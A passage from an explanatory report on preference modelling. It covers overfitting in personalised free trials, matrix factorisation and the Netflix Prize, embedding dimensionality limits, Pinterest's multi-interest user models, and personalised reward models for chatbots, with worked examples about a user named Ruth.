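The full version of prospect theory was 71% complete on average even for random data, so its 95% on real data is less impressive than it looks. The version with two probability parameters is both more complete and more restrictive than the other two-parameter version. Adding the third parameter raises completeness by 0.04 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.20, and the two measures alone can't determine whether that is worthwhile. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the result as a frontier of models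 that no other model beats on both measures. Cueva's description length can be used to choose between these models, because it puts fit and flexibility on the same scale. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead refines the completeness measure, so that a theory scores lower if many of its parameter settings predict badly, even if one setting predicts well.

### Personalising a free trial

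An experiment by a software company shows what happens when a model draws too many distinctions between people. The company randomly gave 337,724 new users a free trial of 7, 14 or 30 days. In *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials*, Yoganarasimhan, Barzegary and Pani (2020) used part of the data to train several methods to pick the best trial length for each user from characteristics such as skill level and job. They then estimated how well each method would do on the remaining users by looking at those who happened to have received the trial length it would have picked. The table shows the estimated increase in subscriptions compared with giving everyone 30 days.

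| Policy | Users given 7 days | Gain in training data | Gain in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days for everyone | 100% | 4.34% | 5.59% |
| Causal forest | 91% | 6.09% | 5.71% |
| XGBoost | 70% | 8.98% | 6.17% |
| Lasso | 69% | 7.97% | 6.81% |
| Linear regression | 52% | 8.21% | 4.83% |
| Random forest | 44% | 18.67% | 1.32% |

Random forest, which averages many decision trees, looked far better than the other methods in training. With new users, it produced less than half the benefit of giving everyone seven days, because it had found differences between users that weren't there. Lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that reduces weak effects to zero, so it treats users alike unless the data provide strong evidence of a difference. It did best, while ordinary regression on the same variables did worse than no personalisation.

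XGBoost also combines many decision trees and came second, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the ranking. The best policies drew a moderate number of distinctions. Even the best one raised the estimated subscription rate only from 15.44%, with seven days for everyone, to 15.62%. The experiment measured sales, so it doesn't show whether users were better off.

### Models with more parameters than data

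Large neural networks seem to contradict this. They often have more parameters than training examples and can fit those examples perfectly, yet they predict new ones well. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) describes a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls and then rises, as the textbook account predicts. But once the model is big enough to fit the training data exactly, enlarging it further can reduce the error again.

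One explanation for double descent is that a very large model can fit the same data in many ways, and training tends to produce a smooth fit. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes double descent to such built-in tendencies, called inductive biases. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) argues that double descent doesn't contradict the trade-off between bias and variance, because the textbook result concerns new answers to the same questions. Double descent appears only with new questions, for which variance can fall as a model grows.

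Double descent means that a designer can't reject a model of Ruth just because it has billions of parameters, but has to test it on choices that weren't used to train it. Making the model larger doesn't add information to her answers, though. If likings and answering errors both follow bell curves, 0.167 is the lowest average error that any method can achieve from two answers and knowledge of the population. A larger model can do better only by using something else, such as her other choices or more detailed knowledge of people like her. Liu and Zhang's network had this kind of advantage because it used what it had learned from other tasks.

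### Predicting choices and helping people

All these methods score a model on its predictions, but an assistant also has to choose what to do. In the free-trial experiment, lasso and ordinary regression tied for the worst predictions of who would subscribe, yet lasso produced the best policy. Random forest made the second-best predictions and produced the worst personalised policy. Predicting that keen users will subscribe doesn't help to choose a trial length if they would subscribe whatever the length.

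A model can also have large errors that don't affect the decision. Suppose curry is worth 3.0 to Ruth and fish pie 2.9. A model that values them at 5 and 4 is far off on both but still picks the right dinner, while one that values them at 2.9 and 3.0 is off by only 0.1 on each and picks the wrong one. Raj's correction for rating habits improves the predicted scores without changing which of two replies scores higher for a given rater, so it can't help an assistant that just picks the top-scoring reply. It can still matter in training, where the size of a score affects how much the chatbot changes.

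Studies of personalised chatbots provide similar evidence. Raj cites a 2025 study by Rezk and colleagues, who found rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between how accurately reward models predicted people's choices and how well the resulting chatbots performed. At those correlations, ignoring ties, the more accurate of two reward models would produce the better chatbot only about 54% to 66% of the time. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that studies have produced conflicting results on whether personalisation helps, and that models without it often do as well or better.

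An accurate model can lead an assistant to behave badly when people's choices don't reflect what is good for them. Suppose that after a late shift, Ruth tends to choose the first dinner on the list. A model that includes this habit will predict her choices better, but the assistant still has to decide which dinner to list first.

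## How many dimensions of taste do recommender systems need?

Film and video services have records of millions of people's choices, so they can test much finer models than Ruth's assistant could learn from Ruth alone. In most of these models, an algorithm infers the dimensions of taste from the pattern of ratings. The designer decides how many dimensions there should be, but doesn't choose the attributes they represent, such as price or spiciness.

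### Matrix factorisation

The classic method is matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) explain in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. It gives every user and every item a vector, which is a list of numbers with one number for each dimension. An item's numbers show how much of each dimension it has, and a user's numbers show how much they like that dimension. A dimension of film taste might turn out to be comedy versus drama, or "quirkiness", or something nobody can name. The result is a low-rank model, meaning one that describes every person by weights on a small set of shared dimensions. (Some reward models for chatbots use the same idea.)

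The predicted liking is a weighted sum, like the one that scored Ruth's dinners earlier, with the user's numbers as the weights. This sum is the dot product of the two vectors. Suppose a model of dinners has two dimensions, which happen to look like heat and richness. Ruth's vector is (1, −0.5), and her neighbour Sam's is (−0.5, 1).

| Dinner | Vector | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lentil curry | (1, −0.4) | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 |
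| Macaroni cheese | (−0.6, 1) | −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1 | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 |
| Lamb korma | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 | −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 |

These scores are measured in stars above or below a baseline, which covers everything except individual taste. If the average rating is 3.5 stars, people rate the curry 0.2 above average, and Ruth tends to rate 0.3 below average, then her baseline for the curry is 3.4. The model predicts she will give it 3.4 + 1.2 = 4.6 stars.

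The algorithm finds the vectors and baselines by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{known ratings}} (r_{ui} - \mu - b_u - b_i - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda\,(\lVert p_u\rVert^2 + \lVert q_i\rVert^2 + b_u^2 + b_i^2)$$

where *r*<sub>ui</sub> is user *u*'s rating of item *i*, μ is the average rating, the *b* terms are the baseline adjustments, and *p*<sub>u</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are the vectors. The first part of the formula penalises errors, and the second penalises large numbers. A vector therefore moves far from zero only if the ratings justify it. Designers usually choose λ by cross-validation.

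One way to do the minimising is to correct the vectors after each rating. Suppose Ruth gives the curry only 4 stars, so the error *e* is −0.6. The algorithm adds γ(*e* *q* − λ*p*) to her vector, where γ sets the step size. If γ and λ are both 0.1, her vector moves from (1, −0.5) to about (0.93, −0.47), and its contribution to her predicted rating falls from 1.2 to 1.12. The algorithm corrects the curry's vector in the same way, so Ruth's rating also slightly changes Sam's predicted rating.

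### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to the first team that could reduce the error of its recommender by 10%. It released more than 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by about 480,000 users. Koren and Bell report in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* how the root mean square error of three models, measured in stars, fell as the number of dimensions grew.

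| Model | 10 dimensions | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix factorisation | 0.9140 | 0.9074 | 0.9046 | 0.9025 | 0.9009 |
| Also uses which films each user chose to rate | 0.9131 | 0.9032 | 0.8952 | 0.8924 | 0.8911 |
| Also lets tastes and baselines change over time | 0.8971 | 0.8891 | 0.8824 | 0.8805 | 0.8799 |

Netflix's own system had an error of 0.9514, and the prize required 0.8563. A model that used only the fixed baselines, with no taste dimensions, had an error of 0.9799. Ten dimensions gave the plain model 83% of the improvement that 200 did. Going from 10 to 20 reduced the error by 0.0066, but going from 100 to 200 reduced it by only 0.0016. Koren and Bell cite evidence that even small reductions can noticeably improve the few items at the top of a list. Koren and colleagues took one version up to 1,500 dimensions, and accuracy kept improving.

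More dimensions didn't make the model worse, even though each one adds a number for every user and every film. With 200 dimensions, the plain model has about 100 million numbers, roughly one for each rating. Without the penalty on large values, it would fit a great deal of noise.

Adding detail about time improved predictions more than adding dimensions did. The time-aware model with 10 dimensions was more accurate than the plain model with 200. Even without taste dimensions, letting the baselines change over time reduced the error from 0.9799 to 0.9555, almost as low as that of Netflix's own system. About half of this reduction came from adjusting each user's baseline separately for each day they rated films. The films' baselines needed adjusting only about every ten weeks.

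Koren and Bell explain that a daily adjustment helps by cleaning the data. If Ruth is in a good mood one evening and rates everything highly, the adjustment accounts for her mood, so the model doesn't treat it as a lasting taste. The adjustment itself can't predict ratings on future days, because the model has no data for those days.

A comparison between models of different sizes can mislead if their designers tuned some more carefully than others. *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (2021) retested an older form of matrix factorisation that had done poorly in published comparisons. Better tuning allowed the method to beat its earlier results on film data with only 64 dimensions. It still needed 512 dimensions to beat one strong rival on that data, and 1,024 to beat another on music data.

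### Rankings that a small model rules out

A model with few dimensions can have low average error and still be unable to represent some preferences. In a model with one dimension and no baselines, every user gets either the same ranking or its reverse. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) proves that with *n* items and *d* dimensions, the dot product can produce at most *n*<sup>2*d*</sup> different rankings. With 20 dinners and two dimensions, that is at most 160,000 of the 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

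If a model has too few dimensions, some dinners can't rank first for any user. Suppose a vegetable bake has the vector (0.2, 0.3), halfway between the curry and the macaroni cheese, and all three have the same baseline. Every user's score for the bake is then halfway between their scores for the other two, so it is never higher than both. The model can't represent someone whose favourite dinner is the bake unless it has another dimension on which the bake isn't halfway between the others.

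Ohsaka and Togashi tested models of different sizes on films, songs and consumer products. The smallest models were much more biased towards popular items than the larger ones. Accuracy on the film data levelled off at about 1,024 dimensions, but larger models could still do better on the other two datasets. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably choose the smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

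*Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) traces part of this bias to training. Each time a user likes an item, the algorithm moves the item's vector towards the user's. A hit has so many fans that the average of their vectors is close to the average for all users, so the vectors of hits point in much the same direction. Popularity becomes the model's main axis, leaving little room for anything else if the model has few dimensions.

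The bias can also reinforce itself. Ohsaka and Togashi simulated a service that starts with half of each user's known likes, recommends 50 items to each user, adds the ones they like to its data, and retrains. Models with more dimensions discovered more of what users liked and collected data on many more items. On the film data, models with 128 and 256 dimensions did worse than one with 64 in the first round, but better afterwards. Standard tests cover only the first round, so they would have favoured the 64-dimension model. The simulation used old ratings and couldn't show how people react to recommendations, but it gives a reason to use a finer model than the current data seem to justify.

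### Sets of results that vectors can't return

Many search engines work like matrix factorisation. They turn each query and each document into a vector, called an embedding, and return the documents with the highest dot products. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions it takes for some query to return any given set of *k* documents out of *n*. If every vector has length 1 and the right documents must outscore the rest by at least 2γ, then

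$$d \ge \frac{\ln \binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 52 dimensions for returning every possible set of ten documents from a million. The real requirement can be much higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to return every possible pair from 100 documents, they needed more than 18 dimensions, though the formula's minimum is 4.

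They also built a test from people's likes. It has 50,000 short profiles (Jon, for example, likes Hawaiian pizza and sports cars) and 1,000 questions about who likes a certain thing, each with two right answers. Leading embedding models, with up to 4,096 dimensions, struggled to place even 20% of the right answers among their top 100 results. The models also failed on a version with only 46 profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, got every answer right on that version when given all the profiles and questions together.

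A lack of dimensions can't explain the failure on the small version, because Weller and colleagues found that 12 were enough when they fitted the vectors directly to the answers. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the number of dimensions needed for the widest possible gap in scores grows only in proportion to *k* log(*n*/*k*), where *k* is the size of the set and *n* is the size of the catalogue. For sets of ten, a catalogue of a billion items needs only about 1.6 times as many dimensions as a catalogue of a million. They also found that a different training objective succeeded with far fewer dimensions than the one Weller and colleagues had mainly used.

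Training therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than geometry for short lists of recommendations. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) makes a similar point about search, where a model may fail to learn the right query vector even though one exists. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* that adding dimensions improved searches similar to the training data, with diminishing returns, but made results worse on some unfamiliar tasks.

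### One person with several interests

A single vector also works badly for someone with unrelated interests. Suppose Ruth loves fiery curries, with the vector (1, 0), and rich puddings, with the vector (0, 1). If the system represents her by the average, (0.5, 0.5), a curry and a pudding each score 0.5, but chilli ice cream, at (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.7 and ranks first. Adding dimensions doesn't remove the problem, because the average of two vectors still lies halfway between them.

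In *PinnerSage*, Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues (2020) averaged the vectors of three pins, which are images people save on the app Pinterest. The pins were about painting, shoes and science fiction, and the average was closest to the idea of an energy-boosting breakfast.

Pinterest's PinnerSage system gives each user a variable number of vectors. It starts with each pin the user saved or clicked in the last 90 days in its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, and stops when the next merger would combine pins that are too different. A light user might end up with 3 to 5 clusters and a heavy user with 75 to 100. The system represents each cluster by its most central pin, because an average could land on a different topic. It also gives more weight to clusters the user has visited often and recently.

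PinnerSage uses at most three clusters at a time to find recommendations, picking them at random in proportion to their weights. Pal and colleagues tested it on users' later behaviour. The table shows improvements over a system that only looked for pins similar to the last one.

| How the system represents a user | Later pins similar to a recommendation | Later pins actually recommended |
|---|---|---|
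| Average of past pins, favouring recent ones | +28% | +14% |
| Best single vector from a neural network | +31% | +16% |
| PinnerSage, one cluster at a time | +33% | +18% |
| Five clusters for every user | +91% | +68% |
| PinnerSage, three clusters at a time | +110% | +88% |

Using several vectors helped far more than improving the single one. Letting the number of clusters vary also worked better than fixing it at five, although the two versions used different clustering methods, which may explain some of the difference. Using more than three clusters at once added little relevance, since people usually pursue only a few interests in a day. Pinterest could therefore keep a detailed model of each user and consult only a small part of it at a time.

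The gains were smaller when Pinterest tested the system on live users. Compared with a single average vector, PinnerSage increased the number of saves and clicks by 4% on the home feed and 20% in shopping.

### New users

The model has none of this detail about someone who has just joined. If Ruth has rated nothing, the penalty on large values sets her vector to zero. The model then predicts the same ratings for her as for any other newcomer, and recommends whatever people rate most highly. Her first rating can move her vector only along the direction of the dinner she rated. If the dinners' vectors stay fixed, three ratings can move it along at most three independent directions, even in a model with 200 dimensions.

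The baselines use partial pooling, which combines a user's own ratings with the group's and gives the user's more weight as they rate more films. In a simple version that Koren and Bell describe, the group has the same weight as ten of the user's own ratings. The average Netflix user had rated 208 films, so their own ratings got 95% of the weight, compared with 17% for a user who had rated only two.

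Designers can improve on a single default for new users by using other clues to their tastes. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Mnih and Salakhutdinov, 2007) assumes that people who have rated similar sets of films have similar tastes. Koren and colleagues add vectors for what a user has browsed or bought, and for traits such as age group and income level. With these clues, the system can assign newcomers a group's tastes until it has enough data to model their own.

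### Histories instead of fixed vectors

The largest platforms now give their models a long record of what each user did, and the models weight parts of that record differently for each recommendation. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, uses up to 10,000 past events per user. Its model compares each candidate video with every event in the user's history and gives the most relevant events the most weight (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Make It Long, Keep It Fast*). If the candidate is a cooking video, the model can rely mainly on how the user responded to other cooking videos, without averaging in their responses to football videos.

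As Guan and colleagues lengthened each user's history from 500 events to 10,000, their model steadily improved at predicting whether users would finish a video. To save computing power, the model doesn't compare past events with one another, which would take up to 100 million comparisons per user. Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), engineers at Meta, disagree with this shortcut. In *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, they found that comparing past events improved predictions, and they reduced the computation needed by comparing only some of them. Their system uses histories of 16,000 events and serves billions of users. They report increases of 4% to 8% in consumption and engagement, and of 0.217% in the company's topline metrics.

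Other platforms report gains too. Kuaishou, another Chinese video service, tested a larger model on 5% of its traffic for a week. According to *UniFormer* (2026), watch time rose by 0.7% in its main app and 1.1% in its lighter one, while total time in the apps rose by 0.1% and 0.3%. Pinterest has trained a model with more than 20 billion parameters on its users' activity, which it adapts to different tasks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *PinFM* that the model increased engagement with new items by 20%. *TransAct V2* (2025) reports that, in offline tests, another Pinterest model improved predictions of saves by 8.9% when it used only users' recent activity and by 13.3% when it also used their lifelong histories.

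Finer models therefore still bring measurable gains, but companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, and they often change several things at once. Most of these tests also measured how much people used an app, which is a doubtful measure of what is good for them. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026), a study of a billion-parameter model, warns that size alone doesn't guarantee better recommendations and that how much they can improve depends on the task.

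The gains also depend on having enough data. *Don't Waste It* (2025) tested longer histories on a fixed dataset, where lengthening each history left fewer examples to train on. A standard model gained little from more than 20 past items. When the designers built in some human knowledge about the structure of users' interests, the same model kept improving with longer histories, though by less and less.

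## Should the model describe everyone, a group or one individual?

A chatbot usually has much less data about its users than a film service does. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses part of PRISM, a popular collection of people's choices between chatbot replies. The average person in that part had made about 21 choices, compared with 208 ratings for the average Netflix user. With so little data, a designer has to decide whether to model each person, sort people into groups, or use the same model for everyone.

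### What is a description of a person worth?

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared four inputs for a language model, called the decoder, that predicts a person's ratings of new items. The inputs were no information about the person, their demographics, some of their past ratings, and a value profile. A value profile is a short text about the person's values, such as "high tolerance for offensive language", that another language model writes from their past ratings.

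Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each kind of information, using half of the raters, and tested it on the other half. They measured usable information by how much it improved the predictions:

$$I = \text{average of } \left[-\log_2 P(y \mid x)\right] \;-\; \text{average of } \left[-\log_2 P(y \mid x, g)\right]$$

Here *y* is the person's rating, *x* is the item, and *g* is the information about the person given to the decoder. Suppose that a decoder given no information about Ruth assigns each of her actual answers a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of one bit per answer. With her value profile, the probability rises to 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.74 bits. With her past ratings, the probability rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.62 bits. The profile therefore provides 0.26 bits of usable information per answer and the past ratings provide 0.38, so the profile keeps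 about 70% of the usable information in the ratings.

The study used four large datasets covering toxic chatbot conversations, hate speech, moral judgements and Americans' opinions on public questions. Past ratings contained the most usable information in all four, and profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro kept more than 70% of it. Demographics usually added little, except in the opinion survey, where people's politics predicted many of their answers and demographics were at least as informative as profiles.

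A profile loses some information, but Ruth could read hers and correct it. When Gemini was given two profiles and two sets of predictions, it matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. The decoder therefore seems to use the profiles in a way that makes sense to a reader. The quality of the writing also matters, because profiles written by two smaller models didn't improve predictions of toxicity ratings.

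### Sorting people into a few types

Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether a few shared profiles could replace the individual ones. They picked 100 profiles at random and measured how well each predicted every person's known ratings. An algorithm then looked for the set of two, four or eight profiles that gave the best predictions when each person was matched to the profile that best predicted their ratings. A new person gets the profile in that set that best predicts the ratings they have already given.

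Sorting people into two clusters kept 60% of the usable information in their past responses for toxicity ratings and 51% for the opinion questions. Eight clusters predicted about as well as individual profiles on both. Assigning someone to one of eight clusters takes at most three bits, so a model can sort people into only a few groups and still describe each group's tastes in detail.

Clustering kept much less information on hate speech and moral judgements, though still at least 20%. The moral judgements are weak evidence about people, because the "raters" in that dataset are about 4,500 separate values, rights and duties. The hate-speech raters were people, and their profiles mention tolerances that needn't go together, such as for profanity, stereotypes and strong opinions. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also have missed better clusters.

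The clusters predicted better than the best single demographic question that divided people into at least as many groups. On the opinion questions, they largely reproduced the divide between liberals and conservatives, although the algorithm wasn't given anyone's political leaning. On toxicity, the clusters differed mainly in how sensitive people were to offensive language, and people in every demographic group were spread almost evenly across them. An assistant could therefore learn little about Ruth's sensitivity from her age or country.

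### Blending shared tastes

Clusters force each person into a single type. Low-rank reward models let people mix types, much as matrix factorisation does for films. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* gives their usual form:

$$R_i(x, a) = \lambda_i \cdot \phi(x, a)$$

Here λ<sub>i</sub> holds person *i*'s weights and φ(*x*, *a*) is the vector for reply *a* to request *x*. A neural network computes φ from the text, so the model can score a reply that nobody has rated. For a new user, the model has to learn only that person's weights.

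Two such methods, PReF and LoRe, appeared in 2025. PReF gets its starting values by factorising a table of people's choices, with a row for each pair of replies and a column for each user. LoRe learns a few shared reward functions and describes each person as a weighted blend of them. The weights add up to one and can't be negative, so LoRe can represent a dislike of jokes only if one of the shared functions penalises jokes.

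Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for a short, readable list of preference dimensions. They took 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots, and asked GPT-4o why each voter might have preferred the winner. GPT-4o gave 4,469 distinct reasons and then merged them into 230 categories. The 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the votes covered more than 89% of the reasons. The most common were clarity (in 48% of votes), thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%) and conciseness (15%).

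A person's weights on 21 categories would take about as many numbers as the middling model of Ruth's dinners. But the 89% is a share of the reasons that GPT-4o suggested, so Vodrahalli and colleagues go too far when they describe it as a share of the variation between individuals. A reason that almost everyone has, such as clarity, does little to tell people apart. Voters may differ mainly in how they trade one quality against another, which a count of reasons can't measure.

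Fifty people checked the reasons by guessing why someone else had preferred a reply. They picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other" only 8%. The list therefore seems to cover the reasons people can easily think of, though people can be wrong even about their own. The categories can still be useful. GPT-4 ranked first overall but third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 in first place, so someone who cares mostly about brevity might be better off with the older model.

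### How far do people disagree about chatbots?

A single model would be enough if everyone liked the same replies. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Garbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average correlation was only 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation near zero or below. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43.

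The true level of agreement can't depend on which formula the researchers use, so a difference this large suggests that the personal rankings are noisy. A ranking of 20 chatbots involves 190 pairs, and each vote compares only one. Someone who agreed completely with the majority could still get an odd ranking from a few dozen votes. A better test would split each user's votes in half. If the two halves agreed with each other more than with other people's votes, the user's tastes would be distinctive.

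In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how far general taste can predict what one person wants. They used 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of points that the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. Human annotators rated both highly for general quality, giving 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 to the answers that covered the points and 4.3 to 4.7 to the others.

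The best reward model had no information about the people but picked the right answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. With the actual lists, accuracy was nearly perfect. General taste therefore accounts for about half the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy. Some of that success may come from the small difference in general quality, and some from people often wanting the same things. Knowledge of the individual could add at most the other half on this test, but the test probably exaggerates the value of that knowledge, since real chatbots don't deliberately avoid what a person wants.

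Getting that benefit from a person's history was difficult. When Ma and colleagues added users' past questions to the input of the reward models, which weren't trained to use such histories, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above its original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of what the person probably wanted.

### Personal models that lose to a common one

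Rezk and colleagues tested several personalised reward models on people who weren't in the main training data. Each model adapted to a new person using some of that person's choices and then predicted the rest. In one test, people had simple either-or preferences about the style of summaries of online posts. Another test used PRISM. For the third, the researchers built a dataset called Pref-LaMP, in which a model had to distinguish the title an author gave a paper from the title of a similar paper.

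| Test | Choices per new person | One model for everyone | LoRe (better version) | PReF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 | 73.7% | 82.6% | 65.3% |
| PRISM (full test set) | 14.5 | 64.5% | 60.3% | 62.7% |
| Paper titles | 49 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 51.5% |

LoRe clearly performed best on the summaries, where people differed in a simple way and had made many choices. On PRISM, no personal model beat the common one. Both results fit the rule that personal estimates are worthwhile only when people differ enough, or provide enough data, to outweigh the noise. The results on paper titles are less informative, because a common model can do well just by judging which title fits the paper.

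PReF did worse than the common model on all three tests. Rezk and colleagues had to change it to score one reply at a time, which may explain some of its poor performance. They also report that some published code didn't reproduce the original results, and that earlier studies often didn't include a common model for comparison.

Rezk and colleagues tested whether an accurate reward model makes a chatbot behave as the person wants. Training a separate chatbot for every user would cost too much, so they used reward-guided decoding, which adds a multiple of the reward to the chatbot's score for each possible next word and picks the word with the highest total. They then checked whether this combined score favoured the replies people had chosen. On the summaries, the correlations between a reward model's own accuracy and the accuracy of the combined score were 0.08 to 0.31, the low figures that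 Raj cites. On PRISM they were 0.17 to 0.29.

Those figures measure how well the models rank existing replies. With the paper titles, Rezk and colleagues could compare a chatbot's titles with the authors' own. The correlation between reward-model accuracy and overlap in wording was slightly negative, at −0.11 to −0.15. The common reward model predicted choices with 85.0% accuracy and one version of LoRe with 65.6%. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot guided by either had the same overlap score, 46.0, compared with 45.5 without guidance.

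A simpler method scored 48.9. It put a few relevant examples of the author's past preferences into the chatbot's prompt and used no reward model. This worked better than reward guidance for chatbots with at least 3 billion parameters, but not for smaller ones. The result agrees with Sorensen and colleagues' finding that past choices contain more usable information than a summary of them. Word overlap is a crude measure of whether an author would like a title, though, and the largest chatbot in these tests was small by current standards.

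Personalisation sometimes helped. On the summaries, guidance from LoRe raised the accuracy of the combined score to 81%, compared with about 60% with the common reward model and 62% to 65% with no guidance. Ma and colleagues' benchmark is meant to predict how well reward models guide chatbots, but they also found only modest links between its scores and the quality of the resulting answers. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it trained the chatbot. These correlations were higher than those for two older personalised tests, but they were based on only six reward models.

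### Choosing which facts to use

An assistant may also do worse if it uses too many facts about a person at once. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a list of an imaginary person's preferences and asked which of four options the person would choose on another subject. Each preference reflected a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, was right 25.75% of the time with no list, about the same as guessing. It was right 29.25% of the time with five preferences that reflected a mixture of traits, and 63% of the time with five that reflected the same trait as the question.

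In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.5% when a list of preferences of mixed relevance grew from 5 to 25. The researchers averaged two runs of 200 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The fall may be due to chance and is only weak evidence that extra detail does harm, but it suggests that the 20 added preferences helped little, if at all. Relevance had a larger effect. Accuracy was 30.25% when a search tool picked preferences by similarity of topic, and it rose to 43% after the researchers trained the tool to match personality.

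The test favours describing people by personality, because the researchers used personality traits to generate both the preferences and the questions. Real tastes may follow personality less closely. Still, an assistant could keep a long record and consult only the relevant part, as Pinterest does with its users' many interests.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a group-level model. The system reads a person's past choices, writes a description of what that person probably wants in the current situation, and turns it into a weighted list of criteria for scoring replies. It can repeat this several times and average the scores, which reduces the effect of a single bad guess. It also sorts users into 50 groups and can add the average score that similar users from the same group would give.

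The table shows how often versions of an 8-billion-parameter model picked the reply that the person preferred. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Other researchers had selected them because they were challenging and depended on personal taste.

| Whose preferences the model uses | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, in one common reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Eight similar users' only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
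| The person's own, scored once | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| The person's own, scored 16 times | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The person's own, scored 32 times | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| The person's own, scored 16 times, plus eight similar users' | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| The person's own, scored 16 times, plus 16 similar users' | 72.6% | 64.6% |

The person's own history helped much more than similar users did. Adding eight similar users raised accuracy by one or two points, but scoring the person's own preferences 32 times raised it almost as much. Adding 16 similar users made the predictions worse, presumably because the additional users were less similar to the person.

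This system always gives the person's average score and the group's average score equal weight, unlike partial pooling. A weight that changed with the amount of data might do better.

The number of groups also mattered. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, accuracy improved up to 50 groups, then levelled off, and was slightly lower at 100. Sorensen and colleagues needed only eight clusters to match individual profiles on two datasets, and *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* did best with 10. There seems to be no standard number, because it depends on the task, the amount of data, and whether the groups replace individual models or only supplement them.

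### Why a diverse population can help

These studies disagree about whether personal models are worthwhile. *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, by Kang, looks for a general condition under which they are. It analyses low-rank reward models in which the assistant has to learn both the shared dimensions and each person's weights. Kang measures success by regret, the value lost by acting on a model instead of the person's true preferences.

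The condition is that users' weights differ enough to cover every shared dimension that could change which reply is best for someone. Kang proves that if this holds, an assistant only needs to act on its current best estimate, with some randomness, to keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it runs. If it doesn't hold, worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of interactions, a rate at which each doubling of interactions adds about the same amount. An assistant that learns from a fixed set of past choices needs a number of choices that grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the regret it can tolerate, so halving that regret takes a fixed number of extra choices.

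Differences between people can help the assistant detect its mistakes. In the two-dimensional model of dinners, Ruth's weights on heat and richness were (1, −0.5) and Sam's were (−0.5, 1). Suppose the assistant overestimates a dinner's heat by 0.5 and its richness by 1. Ruth's predicted score changes by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the assistant can never detect the mistake from her choices. Sam's changes by −0.25 + 1 = 0.75, so his choices can reveal it. The mistake would do no harm if everyone had Ruth's tastes, but it would mislead the assistant about someone like Sam.

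Users are guaranteed to be diverse enough if the matrix E[λλ<sup>⊤</sup>], the average across users of the pairwise products of each user's weights, has full rank. This requires at least as many users as dimensions. The summaries in Rezk and colleagues' study came with only ten training users, so those users' weights could cover at most ten dimensions.

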